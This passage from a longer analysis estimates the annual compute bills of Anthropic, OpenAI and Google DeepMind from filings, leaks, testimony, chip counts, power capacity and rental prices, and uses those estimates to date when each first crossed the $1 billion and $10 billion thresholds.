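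This estimate is rough. Anthropic may have used more of its compute for research in the third quarter, which would also lower the ratio and make the true premium smaller. It may also have bought some expensive compute in the second quarter, which would make the premium larger. Without the $1.4 billion, the quarter would have cost about $8.4 billion, and at fourfold annual growth, spending rises by that difference in about six weeks.

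It is also unclear which contracts make up the $5.0 billion. TechCrunch, as summarised by Dina, attributes the weaker margins to deals with smaller cloud providers such as Britain's Nscale. SpaceX may also account for a large part of the $5.0 billion. That arrangement could run until 2029, but Almazora reports that Anthropic can cancel most of it at 90 days' notice, so it may count as "short-term", depending on the filing's definition.

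Anthropic plans to replace the expensive compute with capacity from Anthropic Direct, and TechCrunch judged the dip in margins more likely to be temporary than lasting. If so, Anthropic's compute spending could grow more slowly than its computing capacity for a while, after growing faster in the third quarter.

### Testing a leak against the filing

Before Anthropic published its accounts, the best estimate of its 2025 compute spending was $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI derived this estimate from figures leaked to The Information, a technology news site.

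The filed figure is $7.33 billion, so the estimate was about 7% too low. That is accurate enough for dating a threshold, because at fourfold growth a year, a 7% error shifts the crossing by only about three weeks.

The same leak was much less accurate on total expenses. It showed a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which together with $4.5 billion of revenue implied expenses of $9.7 billion. Anthropic's actual operating expenses were $12.65 billion, so that estimate was 23% too low. This is probably partly because this kind of loss excludes depreciation, and companies often exclude share-based pay too. The figures also came from a December projection that Anthropic itself considered "optimistic".

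Epoch AI estimated that compute made up 70% of Anthropic's 2025 expenses, but the share was 58% in the filed accounts.

The test is weak evidence that the $4.1 billion and the $2.7 billion were each correct, because errors in opposite directions would cancel in the sum. It is also only one case, and a favourable one, because the year was nearly over when the figures leaked. A projection made in September could be further off. Still, the test suggests that a leaked compute figure from late in the year it covers deserves more trust than a compute estimate worked out from a leaked total.

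### OpenAI's series

Epoch AI's estimate of about $7 billion for 2024 depends on how it treated research compute, which the leaked investor documents gave as $1 billion. That figure is amortised, meaning that OpenAI spread each year's spending over several years of accounts.

Doubling the $1 billion, as Epoch AI did, is correct if the period was two years and OpenAI had no earlier research spending to spread. If it did, then the 2024 charge also included a share of the previous year's costs. Suppose research spending triples every year and call the 2024 amount *s*. With two-year spreading, the charge for 2024 is half of *s* plus half of the previous year's *s*/3:

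charge = *s*/2 + *s*/6 = 2*s*/3

A charge of $1 billion then means that OpenAI spent $1.5 billion, not $2 billion. If the cost is spread over three years, the spending comes to $2.1 billion, and over four years, $2.7 billion. Adding the $4.8 billion for training and inference puts the 2024 total between $6.3 billion and $7.5 billion. Epoch AI's figure of about $7 billion is in the middle of that range, so its shortcut caused little error.

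Counting the $1 billion as reported gives $5.8 billion, which is too low. US accounting rules generally require companies to record research costs as expenses when they arise, so spreading them over time was probably specific to the investor documents. If OpenAI publishes audited accounts, its 2024 compute cost may be higher than the leaked numbers for that reason alone.

The projected last quarter adds some uncertainty. If spending was tripling every year, that quarter would account for about 36% of the annual total, so a 20% error in it would change the total by about 7%. Epoch AI also checked the documents against other information. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and was losing a lot of money, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion overall. Inference spending of $1.8 billion is plausible, at about half of revenue. These checks could reveal a gross error, but they are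 too rough to separate $6 billion from $8 billion.

Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 compute spending at about $16 billion. That is 2.4 times the 2024 estimate, somewhat slower than the threefold growth that You finds for OpenAI over a longer period. The exact figure is uncertain, but the reports would have to overstate spending by more than 60% for the true amount to be below $10 billion. The leaked figure for Anthropic was 7% too low.

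OpenAI's figure for 2023 is the weakest in either series because it has to be extrapolated. Dividing 2024's $6.8 billion by You's threefold growth gives $2.3 billion. Fourfold growth would give $1.7 billion, and the slower growth of 2025 would give $2.9 billion. Spending in 2023 could have been under $1 billion only if it grew nearly sevenfold in 2024. Anthropic's spending grew 5.6-fold that year from a much smaller base, so sevenfold growth at OpenAI would be surprising but not impossible.

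### The testimony about 2026

OpenAI's figure for 2026 is the $50 billion Greg Brockman gave in testimony. Brockman is in a position to know the company's plans and had good reason to be careful under oath. But he testified partway through the year, the figure is noticeably round, and it could mean cash payments, including deposits, rather than the cost of the computing OpenAI uses during the year.

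Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. This may be the same information in another form, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. But the commitment makes a large shortfall less likely if contracts require OpenAI to pay most of the money.

An increase from $16 billion to $50 billion is 3.1-fold, close to OpenAI's long-run trend, which is another reason to believe the figure. The total would also be 1.4 to 1.7 times Anthropic's likely bill for the year. OpenAI spent more than twice as much as Anthropic in 2025, but its lead should narrow because Anthropic is growing faster.

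Reports of higher cash burn at OpenAI in late 2026 don't change the estimate by themselves. Cash burn is the amount by which a company's payments exceed its receipts. It can rise because compute costs more than planned, but also because customers pay less than expected, the company hires more people, or it pays suppliers earlier. If burn were $10 billion above plan and all of the excess went on computing used that year, the compute bill would rise from $50 billion to $60 billion. That would matter for estimating a growth trend, but it would still be far below $100 billion.

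A prospectus would settle most of this, but a company can submit a draft to the SEC confidentially, so outsiders may wait months to see it. Anthropic submitted its draft at the start of June 2026, Reuters obtained the main figures in late September, and the public version appeared on 26 October. Third-quarter results followed a week later. Until OpenAI publishes its own accounts, the $50 billion figure is an informed forecast rather than a recorded cost.

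### Losses, cash burn and total costs

Many wrong figures for compute spending are accurate figures for something else. For Anthropic, the most misleading is net loss. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and described it as "driven largely by computing costs". That explanation is wrong, although the total is correct. According to Sacra, $21.9 billion of the loss came from revaluing financial instruments, which also caused most of the net loss in the first half of the year.

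Compute can't have been the main cause of the net loss, because Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on it in total and had $17 billion of revenue. Its operating loss, which excludes the changes in value, was only $567 million. Nolan reported the quarter correctly, attributing the operating loss mainly to expensive short-term compute and most of the net loss to the accounting charge.

Treating a company's net loss as its compute spending can misdate a threshold by years. In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute, less than the $10 billion threshold, but its net loss was about $42 billion, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent $18.8 billion on compute, but its net loss was $104 billion, which could be mistaken for crossing the $100 billion threshold.

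Cash burn, by contrast, usually understates compute spending. Some accounts of OpenAI's finances described its cash burn of about $8 billion in 2025 as what the company "spent". But OpenAI also spent billions of dollars from customers on compute and staff that year, so it could have burned $8 billion and still had a compute bill of $16 billion. Someone who confused the two would conclude that OpenAI hadn't reached $10 billion in 2025. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so it had no operating cash burn even as it ran up its largest compute bill so far.

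Total costs are easy to mistake for compute spending because compute is the largest part of them. Anthropic's operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were about $34.5 billion (revenue of $33.2 billion plus an operating loss of $1.3 billion), and compute was 55% of that, so treating the total as compute would nearly double the figure. The $34 billion reported as OpenAI's total costs likewise includes staff, marketing and other expenses. Compute's share of the total also changes. At Anthropic it fell from a little over 70% in 2024 to 58% in 2025 and 55% in those nine months, so applying one year's share to the next year's total would overstate compute.

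A reader can catch most of these errors by checking whether the word "compute" or "infrastructure" appears next to the number, and whether the number covers a quarter, a year or the life of a contract. A figure described only as "loss", "burn", "costs" or "spending" needs another source before it goes into the series.

### The figures by year

The grades below show how close each figure is likely to be to what audited accounts would give. A means within a few percent, B within about 10%, C within about 25%, and D means that an error of 50% would not be surprising. The grades are judgements, based partly on how accurate the Anthropic leak proved to be. Anthropic's grade for full-year 2026 applies to the midpoint of the range.

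| Company | Period | Compute cost | Type of source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $0.43 billion | Company filing, as given by You | A |
| Anthropic | 2024 | About $2.4 billion | Calculated from press reports of the draft filing | B |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $7.33 billion | Press reports of the draft filing, consistent with filed nine-month figures | A |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | Unaudited accounts in the filing, as given by Sacra | A |
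| Anthropic | 2026, full year | $29 billion to $36 billion | Filed nine months plus a projected quarter | C |
| OpenAI | 2023 | About $2 billion | Extrapolation from 2024 | D |
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $7 billion | Investor documents seen by journalists, adjusted by Epoch AI | C |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $16 billion | Press reports | C |
| OpenAI | 2026, full year | About $50 billion | Sworn testimony about a year in progress | C |

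## Checking a spending figure against chips, power and the cost of clusters

OpenAI's spending figures come from leaks and testimony, but the company has disclosed how much power its data centres could draw at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Those numbers can be used to check a reported bill in two ways. One is to estimate how many chips OpenAI had, then multiply by the hours in a year and the hourly rent per chip. The other is to divide the bill by the power capacity and see whether the cost per gigawatt is believable. Both checks support the $16 billion reported for 2025. They are too rough to tell $16 billion from $20 billion, but they make $8 billion or $34 billion very unlikely.

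### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for about 60% of the total cost of ownership, which spreads the up-front cost over the life of the site and adds the running costs. The estimate is for a site owned by a large US cloud company, powered by the grid and filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each of which connects 72 Blackwell-generation chips.

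Memory accounted for 63% of AI chip component costs in Epoch AI's May 2026 breakdown, up from 52% in early 2024. Electricity matters much less. Epoch AI assumes that the computing equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, so doubling its price would raise the yearly cost of the site by only about 7%.

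Other estimates of the up-front price run from $25 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. S&P Global (2026) gives $25 billion to $30 billion for a site built for inference. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates of about $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia.

The estimates differ partly because they count different power in the gigawatt. Epoch AI distinguishes the power that goes to the chips, to whole servers, to all computing equipment and to the entire facility, including cooling and lighting. A gigawatt of facility power supports fewer servers than a gigawatt of server power, so it costs less. In its database of large sites, Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The $38 billion estimate, which is per gigawatt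 of computing equipment, falls between the two.

The cost of a gigawatt also depends on the chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt data center using Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in all, which leaves roughly $15 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's database lists a similar amount, $14 billion, for everything except computing hardware. If both figures are right, the buildings and power equipment for a gigawatt cost about the same as before, and the increase comes from the racks.

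Morgan Stanley estimates that a data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs twice as much as one full of the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon’s Custom AI* (2026). It also estimates that Nvidia's chips do up to eight times as much computing per watt. A gigawatt is therefore a poor unit for comparing developers that use different chips. Anthropic, for example, relies on custom chips much more than OpenAI does.

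### From the purchase price to a yearly cost

Dividing $38 billion by the number of years the site will last would leave out the cost of the money tied up in it. Epoch AI instead multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, the fixed yearly payment that would repay each dollar with interest over the life of the equipment:

factor = *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Here *r* is the yearly rate of return that investors require and *n* is the life in years. A five-year life and a 6% return give a factor of 0.24, which Epoch AI uses for servers and networking. It uses 0.13 for buildings and power equipment, which last longer.

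Epoch AI's yearly total is $8.5 billion. Working backwards from that total and the two factors, about $24 billion of the $38 billion must be servers and networking, and about $14 billion must be the facility. The yearly cost is then:

- servers and networking: $24 billion × 0.24 = $5.8 billion
- facility: $14 billion × 0.13 = $1.8 billion
- running costs: $0.9 billion

The annual cost depends heavily on how long the servers stay useful. Epoch AI gets about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. A simpler calculation from Foxconn's figures gives a similar result. Foxconn expects annual depreciation of six times the $1.3 billion power bill, or $7.8 billion, which matches $47 billion spread evenly over six years. Adding the power bill brings the total to $9.1 billion a year.

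A company that owns its hardware would report a yearly cost below $8.5 billion, because depreciation leaves out the return to investors. If it wrote off the servers over five years and the facility over 15, it would report about $6.7 billion. A landlord would charge more than $8.5 billion, and one that wanted a 15% return instead of 6% would need about $10.8 billion a year.

### How expensive the largest clusters have become

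The price of the largest cluster has roughly doubled every year. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers, whose performance doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew about 2.6-fold a year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, contained about $7 billion of hardware. If the cost doubles every year, it reaches $200 billion around the start of 2030, which is the projection in ITPro's headline.

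Epoch AI estimates that a site with a gigawatt of server power contains about $30 billion of computing hardware, a little over four times as much as Colossus did in March 2025. At one doubling a year, the trend reaches four times Colossus's level in March 2027, so any site of that size that was fully running in 2026 was ahead of the trend.

A cluster's yearly cost is much lower than its up-front price. At the ratio in Epoch AI's model ($8.5 billion a year for $38 billion up front), a $200 billion cluster would cost its owner about $45 billion a year. A developer using all of it would still need a lot of other compute to reach $100 billion in annual spending.

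### Counting chip-hours

The first check on a developer's bill uses this formula:

compute cost ≈ average H100-equivalents × 8,760 hours × price per H100-equivalent per hour

It uses all the chips the developer has reserved, whether or not they are busy, because a renter pays for idle hours too.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.743 million a year later. The midpoint is 1.06 million, but that is too high for a fleet that grows by a steady percentage, because such a fleet spends most of the year below the midpoint. The average under steady percentage growth is

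(end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start) = 1,357,000 ÷ 1.51 ≈ 900,000

At $2 an hour, the usual price of renting an H100 in this period, 7.9 billion chip-hours cost $15.8 billion, almost exactly what the press reported.

The match is this close partly by luck, since each step has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, which puts the year's average between about 740,000 and 1.04 million. The timing of new capacity adds perhaps 10% to 20% to the margin of error. If OpenAI had added the same number of chips each month, the average would have been the midpoint between the year's starting and ending totals, and the bill would have been $18.7 billion.

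The hourly price of a chip is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $3 an hour for the H100s that trained GPT-4.5, and that range alone changes the result from $12 billion to $24 billion. Market averages for 2025 don't narrow that range much. The rent of one Nvidia chip fell from about $3.20 to $2.80 an hour during the year, according to the market-research firm TrendForce, but the largest cloud companies, which were OpenAI's main suppliers, left their rates mostly unchanged.

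If the errors are independent, the combined range is roughly $11 billion to $24 billion. That is still narrow enough to catch the most troublesome mistakes with OpenAI's finances, which are treating its cash burn or its total costs as compute spending. Its $8 billion cash burn would imply a price of $1.01 per chip-hour, which is hard to believe for a company that rents from the big clouds. Its total costs of $34 billion would imply $4.31.

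The number of chips comes from OpenAI's power disclosure, not the bill, so the check adds some evidence. Epoch AI also ran the check in reverse. It estimated the fleet from $16 billion and plausible prices, and got a broadly similar size. The power figures and the bill probably both exclude the inference that Microsoft runs on OpenAI's models, so they should cover the same chips.

### Why the check falls short for 2024

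For 2024 the same method gives a much worse match. OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents, an average of about 214,000. At $2 per H100-equivalent-hour, that comes to $3.8 billion for the year, but the reported bill was $6 billion to $7 billion. With a bill of $6.8 billion, OpenAI would have paid $3.62 per H100-equivalent-hour.

Some of the gap is probably real, because OpenAI would have signed many of its contracts during the shortage of 2023 and early 2024, when chips cost more to rent. At $3 an hour, the top of Epoch AI's range, the estimate rises to $5.6 billion.

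OpenAI also used older chips. An A100, the model before the H100, does about a third as many operations per second, so it counts as a third of an H100-equivalent. If an A100 rents for $1.20 an hour, one H100-equivalent of A100s costs about $3.60 an hour.

The capacity figures are also imprecise. OpenAI reported its capacity at the end of 2023 and 2024 to one significant figure, so 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Rounding alone could move the 2024 average by about 15% in either direction. If OpenAI added much of its new capacity early in the year, the average would be up to another 14% higher.

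Together, these explanations are enough to account for the mismatch. A fleet 14% larger on average, at $3 an hour, would have cost $6.4 billion. The mismatch is therefore no reason to reject the leaked 2024 figures, but the chip-hour check gives them little support, because it would have been just as compatible with a bill of $4 billion.

### Counting gigawatts

The power check compares spending directly with power capacity, without converting power into chips. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, averaging about 1.13 over the year if it grew at a steady percentage rate. Dividing the $16 billion spending figure by that average gives $14.2 billion per gigawatt-year (one gigawatt of capacity for a full year).

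The table applies both methods to both years.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average H100-equivalents | 214,000 | 900,000 |
| Estimated cost at $2 an hour | $3.8 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Reported bill | About $6.8 billion | About $16 billion |
| Implied price per H100-equivalent-hour | $3.62 | $2.03 |
| Average capacity | 0.36 gigawatts | 1.13 gigawatts |
| Implied price per gigawatt-year | $18.7 billion | $14.2 billion |

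The price per chip-hour was 1.8 times as high in 2024 as in 2025, while the price per gigawatt-year was only 1.3 times as high. The difference between those ratios comes from the chips, because the average gigawatt held 36% more H100-equivalents in 2025. So about half of the 2024 gap comes from less efficient chips and the other half from capacity that simply cost more. (This split inherits all the rounding in the 0.2 gigawatts.)

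A price of $14.2 billion is high but believable. It is about two-thirds more than Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion for the cost of owning a gigawatt. A landlord's higher required return would explain around 40% of the difference. Older contracts and other services on the same bill, such as storage and ordinary processors, could plausibly explain the rest.

Rounding adds an error of about 5% to the average capacity and the timing of growth adds about 10%, though OpenAI's chart marked the 1.9 gigawatts as an estimate. The bill is less certain, since press reports of it could be wrong by 25%. Given these errors, the price was probably between $10.5 billion and $18 billion per gigawatt-year.

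At $14.2 billion per gigawatt per year, $100 billion pays for about 7 gigawatts running all year (range roughly 5.5 to 9.5). This is an average over the year, so it isn't comparable to a year-end figure. For example, a developer that tripled its capacity from 3.9 to 11.6 gigawatts over the year would average 7 gigawatts.

By the same method, OpenAI's expected compute bill of $50 billion for 2026 implies an average of 3.5 gigawatts over the year. Starting from 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI would end the year with a little under 6, in line with outside forecasts of 5 to 6.

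### Testing OpenAI's price on Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts can be used to test whether OpenAI's price per gigawatt applies to another company. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At OpenAI's price, that capacity would cost about $20 billion a year. But Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion on compute in the quarter before that date and $3.4 billion in the quarter after, an annual rate of $12.7 billion, so the power check would have overestimated its spending by more than half.

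Anthropic thus seems to have paid about $9 billion per gigawatt-year. Its price per chip-hour also looks low. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents implies that Anthropic paid about $1.22 per hour for each, and even the low end of the range for its fleet, 842,000, implies only $1.72.

The most likely reason is that Anthropic rents cheaper custom chips from Amazon and Google. The memo could also be wrong, since a competitor wrote it. Either way, OpenAI's figure of 7 gigawatts for $100 billion does not apply to every company. At Anthropic's price around the end of 2025, $100 billion would have paid for 11 gigawatts. A company that owns its sites and reports only depreciation and running costs would need about 15 gigawatts to reach $100 billion. Google DeepMind could therefore have twice OpenAI's power capacity and a smaller compute bill.

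The price Anthropic pays for compute has probably risen since, because half of its bill in the third quarter of 2026 was for expensive short-term compute. Its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $15 billion a year, covers all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. If it covered only Colossus 1, the full $15 billion would work out to $5.71 per H100-equivalent-hour. The true price is lower because of the Colossus 2 chips, but the contract would have to cover almost three times as many chips as Colossus 1 has for the price to fall to $2.

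### Chip-hour prices in 2026

The price of renting AI chips rose steeply in the first months of 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. AI agents had raised demand, and higher memory prices had made servers so expensive that some operators delayed new sites. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

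Other measures of the same market differ on the size of the increase. The investor Tunguz reported that the rental price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, more than doubled on an index by the data firm Ornn, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Digital Citizen's figures show a rise of about 15%, from slightly below $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by the middle of the year. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for actual H100 rentals from smaller cloud companies, against a median advertised price of $3.53.

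Price indexes from Ornn and its competitor Silicon Data are a weak guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic pays to rent chips. Semafor notes that neither index company can see the biggest companies' private contracts, so both rely on spot prices (the rates for chips rented at short notice) from smaller clouds, and these prices swing more than contract prices. SemiAnalysis divides the market into short-term rentals, contracts of three months to about three years, and contracts of four or five years, and says AI developers dominate the longest contracts.

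Rental prices showed signs of falling in late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older chip, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports the same, but both accounts rely on one SemiAnalysis report to clients. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about the new Blackwell price, so the cut lowered rent for small customers without reducing the biggest bills.

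Further reports followed within days. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* (2026) added that startups were quietly trying to sublet capacity they had rented. Faisal (2026) reports in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* that one of them was a well-known startup with tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue, and that prices for multi-year rentals were falling.

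The companies that compile the indexes were less alarmed. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, relays a TechCrunch report in which Ornn's head of markets described a single dip after the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Silicon Data's head of research had seen no effect on demand. Ornn's price for a B200 was $8.92 an hour in early December, 40% higher than three months earlier, and SemiAnalysis' was $6.62, up 20%.

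The two accounts are compatible. Ornn's indexes had fallen between 9% and 24% from their October and November peaks, depending on the chip, but only after a very steep climb. At the start of December, a B200 cost less to rent than a month earlier but still much more than in the summer. The unsold servers and falling multi-year prices are more worrying, because AI developers rent mostly on long contracts.

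Rents could also have fallen a long way before owners lost money on new hardware. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can support about 24,000 GB300 chips, a later Blackwell model, which works out to 480,000 per gigawatt. If a gigawatt costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, each chip costs about $2 an hour. That is less than a third of the December spot price for a B200, though higher server prices in 2026 will have raised the cost somewhat.

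In the chip-hour check for 2026, the price has to be for the same unit as the chip count. A B200 does a little over twice as many operations per second as an H100, so $6.62 to $8.92 an hour for a B200 is roughly $2.90 to $3.90 per H100-equivalent. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it calculates at the same speed, but it has more memory, and its market rate in late November was $6.53 an hour. With market prices this far apart, the check can't closely estimate a bill for 2026. A better starting point is the price per gigawatt-year that a developer paid in an earlier year, adjusted for any new contracts with known prices.

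### What a fall in rents does to the bill

If rents fall, a developer can spend less on the same chips. Suppose a developer rents an average of 7 gigawatts of compute over a year at $14.2 billion per gigawatt, which comes to about $100 billion. If rents were 20% lower, the same chips would cost about $80 billion, and the developer would miss the $100 billion threshold.

Most of the bill would not change at once, because long contracts fix the price. The bill changes by the percentage change in rents times the share of contracts that come up for renewal. Anthropic is unusually exposed, with half of its third-quarter bill in short-term compute. A 20% fall in rents would lower such a bill by 10%, or about $1 billion a quarter. A developer with only a tenth of its compute on short contracts would save 2% from the same fall.

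Anthropic's H200s are a different case because giving them up reduces its computing power as well as its spending. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 chips cost $2.2 billion a year, and their capacity is equal to about 4% of the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Someone who saw only the lower spending couldn't tell whether Anthropic had given up chips or was paying less for them.

Lower rents can also raise spending if developers rent more in response. A fixed budget buys 25% more chip-hours after a 20% fall in price, and a developer that was short of compute might well increase its budget too. By contrast, Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of using AI models fell sharply in 2026 and usage surged, but growth in customers' spending slowed.

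If a developer's spending triples every year, a 20% fall across its whole bill delays a threshold by about two and a half months, and a 10% fall by about five weeks. Because the thresholds apply to calendar years, even these short delays can move a crossing into the next year. A developer on course to spend $105 billion in 2027 would spend $94.5 billion after a 10% fall, and would not cross $100 billion until 2028.

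## Dating the first one-billion and ten-billion-dollar years

Under the resolution rule, one developer's annual compute cost most likely first passed $1 billion in 2023, and it first passed $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI crossed the threshold in both years. The 2025 date is secure because OpenAI's cost was far above $10 billion and no rival could plausibly have reached that level in 2024. The 2023 date is less certain because nobody has reported what OpenAI spent that year, and Google DeepMind may have passed $1 billion at about the same time.

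### OpenAI's first billion

Extrapolating back from 2024 suggests that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on compute in 2023. Its chip count provides a separate check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. If that number quadrupled during the year, as it did in each of the next two years, OpenAI had an average of about 56,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, which supplied about 490 million chip-hours. It would then have spent more than $1 billion if it paid more than about $2.05 per chip-hour.

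The 2023 compute bill probably exceeded $1 billion. An H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which would make the bill $1.5 billion. Willison (2024) quotes a report, based on a leak in summer 2024, that OpenAI was renting the equivalent of 350,000 A100s from Microsoft and using about 290,000 of them to run ChatGPT. The same report put inference at $4 billion a year, or about $4.70 per H100-equivalent-hour if those 290,000 did all of it. Investor documents later put inference at only $1.8 billion, or about $2.10 per hour. At these two prices, the 2023 bill would be $2.3 billion or just over $1 billion.

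The power figures suggest that OpenAI passed $1 billion in 2023 by a wider margin. Its capacity reached 0.2 gigawatts at the end of that year, so it averaged about 0.12 gigawatts if it tripled during the year. A bill of $1 billion would then mean $8.3 billion per gigawatt-year. OpenAI paid more than twice that rate in 2024, and even a company that owned its data centres would have paid slightly more than $8.3 billion.

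OpenAI would have spent less than $1 billion only if several low assumptions all held. Even if the 0.2 gigawatts was 0.15 before rounding, and capacity grew tenfold during the year so that most of it arrived late, the bill would still have been $1.1 billion at OpenAI's 2024 price. It falls to about $0.8 billion only at the cheaper 2025 price.

OpenAI's compute spending probably did not reach $1 billion in 2022. Dividing the 2023 estimate by three gives less than $0.8 billion for 2022, and the true figure was probably lower still. sentinel-dkg's *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race* (2026) lists Greg Brockman's testimony that OpenAI spent $30 million on computing in 2017. Growth at a constant rate from there to $6.8 billion in 2024 would put 2022 at about $1.4 billion, but growth was almost certainly not constant, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and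 had few users to serve for nearly all of that year.

A reasonable split for OpenAI is about 85% for 2023, 10% for 2024 and 5% for 2022.

### Ten billion for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI spent well under $10 billion on compute in 2024 and a reported $16.3 billion in 2025. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* (2024) reports a mid-2024 estimate of only $8.5 billion for all of OpenAI's operating expenses, including staff.

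A securities filing by Nvidia also provides some evidence for 2025. In it, Nvidia reported that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI describes itself in those words. Nvidia gave no amount, so the filing doesn't settle whether the figure was $16 billion or $12 billion, but Nvidia had no need to make OpenAI's accounts look good.

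Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so 2026 was its first ten-billion-dollar year. Its quarterly accounts show that it had spent $8.9 billion by the end of June 2026 and averaged $107 million a day over the next three months, so its total for the year passed $10 billion around the middle of July. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly through 2025, its total passed $10 billion in late September of that year, about ten months before Anthropic's.

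Other measures give different dates for the same two companies. OpenAI's run rate reached $10 billion around New Year 2025, and Anthropic's did in the fourth quarter of 2025. If only research and training counted, OpenAI would not reach $10 billion until 2026, because Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025.

### How much of Google's compute goes to DeepMind

Whether DeepMind reached a threshold before OpenAI depends on its share of Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that share separately for the half of Google's machine-learning compute that serves the cloud business and the half that Google uses itself:

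DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 0.35 (cloud) + 0.50 × 0.57 (internal) = 0.46

The 0.35 covers Gemini models that businesses use through Google Cloud. The rest of the cloud half goes to customers who rent chips or run other companies' models. Epoch AI reasons that business use of Gemini took less than one million of the roughly two million H100-equivalents in the cloud half. Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to sell more AI to businesses than Google does, and Anthropic's entire inference fleet probably had fewer than one million H100-equivalents.

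The 0.57, which covers DeepMind's research and training, the Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in Google Search, is harder to support. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone took about 40% of all Google's compute. That would be four-fifths of the half Google uses internally, and Gemini's consumer products could easily use up the rest, leaving nothing for advertising, maps or translation. This is hard to believe, because Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and Meta runs enormous recommendation models.

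If DeepMind's part of the internal half were 40%, its overall share would fall to 38%, and if it were 80%, its share would rise to 58%. About 3.4 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, so DeepMind's fleet would be between 1.3 million and 2 million, depending on that guess.

Epoch AI's full range for DeepMind in December 2025 is 1.0 million to 2.5 million, with a median of 1.58 million. If the errors in this estimate and the one for OpenAI are independent and roughly symmetrical on a log scale, there is about a 40% chance that DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI.

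### Whether DeepMind could have crossed before OpenAI

DeepMind's computing is much cheaper than OpenAI's. Epoch AI infers a cost of under $1 per H100-equivalent-hour. DeepMind's fleet grew from about 420,000 to 1.58 million during 2025, an average of roughly 880,000. At $1 an hour, it cost $7.7 billion. Taking the low or high end of the range for both years gives $4.5 billion or $13 billion. (At the price OpenAI paid, the same average fleet would have cost almost as much as OpenAI's.)

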